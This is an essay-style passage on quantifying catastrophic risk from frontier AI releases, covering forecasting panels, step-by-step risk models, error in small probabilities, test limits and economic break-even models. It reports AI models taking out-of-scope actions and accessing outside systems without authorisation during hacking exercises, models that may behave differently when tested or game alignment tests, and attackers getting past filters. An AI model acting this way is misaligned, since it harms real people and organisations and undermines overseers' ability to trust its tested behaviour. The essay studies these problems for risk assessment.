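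The main evidence for trusting these forecasts comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that scores predictions against what later happens. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the result in July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models had kept improving. Even if the models are as good as the best human forecasters, the test shows this only for questions that have already been settled, and a forecast about 2050 can't be scored for a long time.

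### Forecasts tied to a capability

Panels become more useful for a release decision when the question includes something a company can test. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological weapons in a July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, who estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that language models had reached certain abilities, or that certain safeguards existed.

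The median expert put the baseline probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed any of several hypothetical AI abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The expected number of deaths is therefore at least 300 a year at the baseline and at least 1,500 at the higher probability. A company could weigh the extra 1,200 expected deaths a year against a model's benefits, which it cannot do with a p(doom).

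Participants also considered requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests, and protecting the AI models themselves against misuse. In two of the scenarios, AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In both, the two measures together brought the risk back close to the baseline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. An AI company controls only the protections on its own models, so whether its release is safe may depend on whether gene-synthesis firms check their orders.

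The 0.3% baseline is an average over all the futures an expert considers possible, including those in which models gain the ability, so the rise to 1.5% does not exactly measure the ability's effect. If an expert gives both figures and thinks the ability has a 10% chance of arriving in time, the futures with the ability contribute 10% × 1.5% = 0.15 percentage points to the baseline. The remaining 0.15 points come from the other 90% of futures, where the annual risk must be about 0.17%. For this expert, the risk is about nine times as high with the ability as without it, whereas the published figures differ by a factor of five.

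Some of that rise may have other causes. If language models can match top virologists, laboratory software is probably better and equipment cheaper too, and both would help an attacker even if a particular company did not release its model.

### Splitting a path to harm into steps

Someone who cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly may still be able to estimate the probability of each step that would lead to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites several attempts to adapt such step-by-step methods from nuclear power and aviation. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a certain valve sticks, but an AI risk analyst usually has to ask experts for the probability of each step, informed where possible by tests of the model.

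For a path with five steps, the calculation is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the probability of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that a company wants to know how likely its new model is to contribute, within a year of release, to a deadly attack on a power grid. The figures below are invented. The central column holds the analyst's best guesses. In the low column each guess is divided by 1.5, and in the high column each is multiplied by 1.5.

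| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group tries to use the model to black out a large region | 13.3% | 20% | 30% |
| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 6.7% | 10% | 15% |
| It breaks into the grid's control systems | 13.3% | 20% | 30% |
| It causes a blackout that lasts for weeks | 6.7% | 10% | 15% |
| More than 1,000 people die | 16.7% | 25% | 37.5% |
| **All five steps** | **1 in 76,000** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 1,300** |

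Few experts would argue over whether a group has a 20% or a 30% chance of breaking in. But if a pessimist's estimate is 1.5 times an optimist's at every step, the pessimist's final risk is almost 58 times as high. If the errors at different steps are unrelated, many of them cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The error can be much larger if an analyst's general outlook pushes every estimate in the same direction.

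Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is easy to forget. Most groups might have a 20% chance of breaking into the control systems, but a group that has defeated the model's safeguards is probably more skilled than most. If its real chance is 40%, the total doubles to 1 in 5,000. The table also covers only one path. The same model could help with attacks on water supplies or hospitals, and a full estimate would have to add the probabilities of all such attacks, including ones nobody has thought of.

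A company can still use the method to find ways to reduce the risk. If better filters halved the chance of getting past the safeguards, the whole risk would halve too. Outsiders could also argue about the 10% instead of about whether the model is "safe". SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has worked on similar quantitative risk models for cyber misuse. Its researchers divide an attack into stages and ask experts how an AI model's score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. The link to test scores is useful because analysts can then estimate the risk from a particular model using its results.

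The field has no standard way to build such models yet. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and consulted 22 experts at a workshop. They produced a list of open questions and priorities.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

A step-by-step model can only cover a disaster that someone has already imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central weakness of current risk analysis. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the paper argues, analysts cannot list the events they should be assigning probabilities to.

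They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes, including what leads to what and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters, who price possible losses for a living, then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers receive a summary of the results, and the process repeats. Each round identifies some disasters that nobody had imagined before, so that their likelihood and cost can be estimated too. An analyst who relied only on past events would have no AI catastrophes to count and might conclude that the risk was zero.

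Carpenter and his co-authors want the writers and underwriters to stay independent of each other, which seems wise, since a person who has just invented a vivid disaster is a poor judge of how likely it is. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because an underwriter who has to price a full story can see how many unlikely events it requires.

Their model has its roots in insurance mathematics. In its simplest form, the total loss up to time t is

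X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at some average rate. If the size of the losses does not depend on how often they occur, the expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. A scenario that underwriters expect once in 500 years, at a cost of $100 billion, therefore adds $200 million a year. That is expected harm again, expressed as something like an insurance premium.

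The United States already asks insurers to work through hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one official exercise, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the instructions specify the wind direction. Insurers have to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks.

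The insurance precedent is more useful for estimating severity than likelihood. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate only the losses. To price an AI scenario, underwriters would also have to estimate its probability, and their experience would help less with that because there are no past cases to draw on. Insurance has little to offer on extinction, since no one would be left to make a claim.

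### From all of AI to one release

A release decision needs the marginal risk of one model:

Δp = P(catastrophe if the company releases the model) − P(catastrophe if it does not).

The leaders' estimates, LEAP and AIRO's headline forecasts all describe the combined effect of many models, made by many companies over years or decades. Dividing such a total by the number of releases gives an average, which may be far from the Δp of any particular release. If the risk by 2030 were 0.3% and companies released a hundred flagship models before then, the average would be 0.003% per release, or about 1 in 33,000. But the two or three most capable models might account for nearly all of the risk, and some of the others might lower it by helping defenders.

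AIRO's one-year forecast put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01%. If that figure is right and already accounts for a particular release, the release adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the year's risk. This upper limit is not very reassuring, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths. It also excludes catastrophes that kill less than a tenth of humanity, and any later harm that occurs because the model helped to build a more dangerous successor.

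Step-by-step models come closest to estimating Δp because an analyst can run them twice, with and without the release. In the power-grid example, suppose the criminals would otherwise use a rival's model that had equally strong safeguards but gave them a 15% chance of breaking into the control systems instead of 20%. The path would then have a probability of 0.75 in 10,000 without the release. The release would add only 0.25 in 10,000, or 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the figure in the table.

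## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

A safety assessment that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion can be trusted only if its reasoning is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this matters. The paper is about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, but its argument applies to any very small estimate.

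### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the assessment's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". An assessment supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument holds.

Suppose that P(X|A), the published figure, is one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument solid gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

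Refining the original estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would leave the total at about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts have made a mistake. A second, independent argument would help far more. If it also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total would drop to about two in a billion.

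People may make errors more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on correct doses, staff gave the wrong dose in roughly 1–2% of the drug administrations that researchers checked.

A risk estimate can be too high or too low, but when it is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for error usually raises it. This effect fades as the estimate grows, and it reverses for estimates close to certainty. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the median in the expert panel described earlier, could easily be wrong in either direction. Estimates for a single release are much smaller, so the effect on them is stronger. In the invented power-grid example, the chance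 that one model would contribute to a deadly attack within a year was 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the analysts have misunderstood how such attacks work, and the risk in that case would be 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 900.

P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that anyone who sets it very low needs an argument for doing so. They hold this even for particle colliders, where a physicist might say the number should be minute because nobody would have a positive reason to expect the Earth's destruction even if the safety argument collapsed. Their case is stronger for AI. A company writes a safety case because its model already has a dangerous ability, so if the argument about safeguards is wrong, it is fairly clear how the model could cause harm.

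The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider shows how a flaw can survive expert review. Its safety report relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. Using an argument of about 30 steps, the report put the risk from one feared type of particle below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the report had overlooked a bias in the evidence. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but the people who switched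 on the collider had not known that.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a dangerous black hole. A number that small mostly measures confidence in the physics, and the chance that some assumption was wrong must have been far greater.

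### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Manhattan Project physicists faced this problem before any nuclear explosion had taken place. They worried that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would be greater at any temperature, so the reaction should die out.

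Their report ended by calling for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", as quoted by Häggström. The finished report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so the people who approved the test cannot have read that sentence in its final form. They relied on wartime calculations and on the judgement of the physicists who had made them.

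The report gives no probability of ignition. The figure of three in a million, which many later accounts attribute to the physicists, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been above three in a million, and the calculated risk came out slightly below that. The figure was therefore originally a limit on acceptable risk, reported second-hand some 17 years after the event. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected it in 1976 and wrote that ignition had been impossible, so there was no probability to quote.

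Bethe correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but the same laboratory later made the kind of mistake that could have made his calculation wrong. In 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. Their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers knew the relevant physics but built too narrow a model from it. Ord and colleagues use the case to distinguish modelling errors like this one from errors in theory or arithmetic.

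Häggström sees a similarity between the 1946 report and the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" gathering resources and copying itself without human help, then added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The 1946 report had a stronger argument, because physicists could calculate the energy gained and lost at each temperature and check whether the gain was ever larger. Nobody has an equivalent equation for what a language model will do, so AI companies rely mainly on tests.

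### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does the dangerous thing they are looking for. If the true probability of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a perfectly clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as ruled out when it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

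and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

So 3,000 clean runs support the claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take three million clean runs, and a popular model may handle far more requests than that in a day. A failure rate close to one in 1,000 is compatible with the 3,000 clean runs and would produce about 1,000 failures in the first million uses. Most failures would do no serious harm, so the probability of catastrophe also depends on what happens after the model fails, and these runs put a limit only on p.

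Even this modest result assumes that each test is a random, independent sample of how people will use the model. Testers tend to write many versions of the same situation. If they think of 30 situations and reword each one 100 times, and the wording makes little difference to the model, then 3,000 clean runs provide little more evidence than 30. The upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

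Attackers also search for failures that other users would meet only by accident. If one wording in 1,000 gets past a filter, an attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of getting through, and a clever attacker will pick wordings that are more likely to work. Once the attacker shares a wording that works, the filter may fail for nearly everyone who copies it.

Changing the setting can change the rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the public version's cyber safeguards.

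Anthropic had also searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000. The institute's rate was nearly 10,000 times higher. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the institute counted a broader class of misbehaviour and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working internet connection. But a company that had seen only the lower rate would have been badly unprepared for the higher one.

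The bound of 3/n also assumes that testers notice every failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of records. The company found them in August while preparing files for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other copies of Claude.

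Ability tests can also be too easy to show the limit of what a model can do. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish that limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background information from Anthropic.

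Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises it is being tested. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.

### A disagreement that discussion did not settle

When tests cannot settle a question, companies and governments rely on judgement, and careful judges' estimates of AI risk differ by large factors. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants for the probability that AI systems in general, rather than one release, would cause human extinction by 2100. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a median estimate of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists, about eight times as high. Participants had months to exchange arguments and could earn money for persuasive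 ones, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried a smaller and more intensive exercise, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. Over that time, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

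The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The best near-term crux they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. They understood each other's positions fairly well, and both thought very powerful AI likely by 2100. Their deeper disagreement was about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave about 40%.

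The tournament forecasts that can already be checked do not clearly show which group deserves more trust on extinction risk. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Across all the short-term questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to the chance of extinction they gave. The superforecasters' larger error about AI progress is a reason to distrust their timing, but it does not settle whether powerful AI would be deadly.

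A decision-maker can still use both sets of numbers by weighting them. Someone who gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right and the worried group a 10% chance should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is roughly 18 times the sceptics' figure.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic is the closest outside look so far at a company's own judgement of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including one used only by its staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

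The rating depends on a chain of claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have unnoticed dangerous aims that shape their behaviour in most situations. Four lines of evidence support this claim: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each of the first three makes such aims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

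Combining several moderately strong arguments is sensible if they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four arguments fails to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together about once in 600 cases. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a kind of deception that none of Anthropic's methods can detect, they will fail together one time in five.

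Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

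A model that is safe because it is too weak will not stay safe as it becomes more capable, though one that is safe because its aims are good might. If METR is right, its agreement about the July models is of little use for judging a much stronger successor, and the companies release stronger models every few months.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. A "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the same methods would often give it to a dangerous model. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the methods give a "low" rating to 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. After a "low" rating, that probability should fall only to about 17%. If the methods gave a "low" rating to just 5% of dangerous models, it would fall to about 1%.

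The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. Unpublished examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so outsiders with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about it.

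In May, METR had reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Much of that evidence came from a small survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a major field.

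By November the disagreement had become more specific. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The incentive to find a low number

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk. A company loses revenue if it finds that its flagship model is above the limit, but it can wrongly find the model below the limit without losing anything that year. The sums involved are enormous. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

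An estimate of risk can come out low without anyone lying. In the power-grid example, choosing the low figure at every step cut the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 76,000, though each choice could be defended on its own. Analysts may also check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, so errors that understate the risk are more likely to remain.

NASA's estimates for the space shuttle are the standard example of how wrong such probabilities can be. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of a shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers, who had schedules and budgets to protect, had underestimated the risk by a factor of more than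 1,000.

An interested party can also describe the evidence in a way that favours it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics complained about Anthropic's letter to Congress on the hacking incidents, in which the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. There was a misconfiguration, since Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation. But it explains how they reached real systems better than it explains why they continued once there.

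Critics have incentives as well. A campaign group raises more money if the danger looks large, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access has reason to stay on good terms with it. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting an assessment between one team that estimates the risk as objectively as it can and another that tries to show that the risk is real. The teams would take turns criticising each other's work. Their members could still be biased, but each team would be looking for hidden assumptions in the other's work.

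### Why a doubtful number may still be worth having

Companies have reason to estimate these probabilities even when the estimates are unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster, argues that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is nothing better to work with when a choice cannot be avoided. A company that refuses to estimate the risk of a release still acts on some view of that risk, and outsiders cannot examine the view unless it is written down.

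A written estimate gives outside critics something specific to challenge. METR could object to the staff survey because Anthropic had reported it. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and revised an earlier rating because of it. Mowshowitz's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses further admissions, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

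Events can also publicly discredit a numerical estimate long before any catastrophe occurs. For example, the first two steps of the power-grid calculation imply a 2% chance each year that criminals planning a blackout will get past the model's safeguards. If that happened in each of the first two years, nearly everyone would conclude that the estimate was too low, even if no blackout had followed. If the company had said only that the risk was "acceptable", no such evidence could show that it was wrong.

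Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies have yet given outsiders much to check. The companies do not usually make claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

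For now, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform release decisions but not determine them. They want companies to set a risk threshold, use it to work out which abilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to adjust its definition of acceptable risk to fit the estimate.

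The argument for using numbers because they can be checked is weaker when the evidence behind them is secret. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

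## How much risk could the benefits justify?

A company that knew exactly how dangerous its model was would still need to know how much risk the benefits could justify. The break-even probability of catastrophe is p* = B/(B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss from a catastrophe, so a larger benefit justifies more risk. Economists have calculated p* for a lasting jump in economic growth, which is about the largest benefit anyone expects from AI. Their estimates for AI as a whole range from about 1 in 87,000 to more than 1 in 3. A single flagship model adds much less benefit, so it can justify much less risk.

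### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must decide whether humanity adopts an advanced AI. If all goes well, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, forever. But there is a probability δ that everyone dies as soon as the planner says yes. The planner wants the highest expected welfare, U, and counts death as zero, so adopting the AI makes sense when

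U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI).

The highest acceptable risk is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

This is the break-even formula in another form. The loss L is the welfare people would have had without AI, and the benefit B is what AI adds to it, so B + L is U(with AI).

Jones then needs to know how much welfare people get from consumption. He uses a standard function,

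u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ),

where c is consumption, γ is risk aversion (how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer), and ū is a constant that determines how much better life is than death. He sets ū so that a year of an average American's life is worth six years of consumption, because American figures put a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person. If γ = 2 and today's average American consumption counts as 1, the function becomes

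u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year. Half of that is the yearly chance of dying, and the other half is impatience, net of births. Adding up all future years gives

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

for each person alive today, where g is the growth rate. With 2% growth, U is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. So

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

The planner should accept up to a 4.9% chance of human extinction for growth that would make people about 150 times as rich in 50 years, instead of 2.7 times. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for other assumptions. The top row uses γ = 1.01.

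| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

At γ = 2, utility is bounded, meaning a year's welfare can never exceed 7, however rich people become. An average American is already at 6, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better, and ordinary growth would have supplied half of that improvement over time anyway. Replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption therefore raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. At γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5, and the cutoff rises from 1.9% to 2.6%.

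At γ = 1, welfare has no ceiling because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. For infinite consumption, this planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists often use values of γ above 1.

In a simpler version of Jones's model, each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries the same small chance of extinction. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner turns the AI on. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and the planner never starts.

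As people get richer they have more to lose, so at some point the planner should stop. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ = 2, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With γ = 1, the planner should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the total risk has reached one in three.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk. If a planner with γ = 2 cared only about people who consume a quarter as much as the average American, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 21%.

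### Longer lives

An AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. Jones models this by cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk then jumps to about 27–30% when the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2 or 3.

The jump is large because the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. The ceiling on welfare limits the value of extra money but not of extra years. If every year of life is worth the same amount, w, then at a discount rate of 2%, an endless series of years is worth w/0.02 = 50w. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises the total to w/0.015 = 66.7w. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%, whatever the value of w. Faster growth adds the last few percentage points.

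Such a high cutoff makes sense only if the dangerous AI is the only way to get the cures. If weaker, safer models would find the same drugs ten years later, the dangerous one should be credited only with ten years of earlier treatment. The planner in Jones's model has no option to wait, although Jones notes that delay may be better while the risk is still falling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the choice of whether to wait.

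Jones also concedes that, in his model, 10% of the population dying is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, which would call for lower cutoffs. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that humans can at least partly offset the risk of individual deaths by having children, but not the risk of extinction.

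### A much lower limit from the same formula

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that a planner should accept for faster growth. Their main example assumes growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and a discount rate of 3%. At γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. At γ = 2, it is about 0.0012%, or 1 in 87,000, which is roughly 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

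One sentence in the revised version of their paper mistakenly gives the limit as 0.0028% instead of 0.28%. Their table lists it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and recalculating it from their formula gives the same figure.

The limits are lower mainly because of the value Growiec and Prettner place on life. The faster growth they assume has the opposite effect, since it makes AI more attractive. They set welfare to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If people now consume $47,000 a year, this means life is worth living on anything above one dollar a year. At γ = 2, people are already within about 0.002% of the highest welfare they could reach, so AI can add almost nothing to it.

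Jones avoids this by adjusting ū for each γ, so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. The last column below uses his value and keeps all of Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
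| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

At γ = 2, their assumptions make a year of life worth about $2.2 billion. Anyone who valued life that highly would hardly ever get into a car, so Jones's figure is a much more believable guide to the risks people accept for themselves. The lower limits might still suit someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that each person faces separately.

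The main calculation also leaves out longer lives. If AI lowered the death rate by half a percentage point, and the discount rate fell with it from 3% to 2.5%, the limit on acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 0.0012% to about 17%. This is because the high value of life would count equally in the risk and the benefit, and so cancel out.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. At γ = 1.5, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this happened at least 196 years from now. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28% of the value of the future, which matches the highest probability of immediate extinction the planner would accept. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to distrust the discounting, which Jones's model also uses.

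### The break-even for one release

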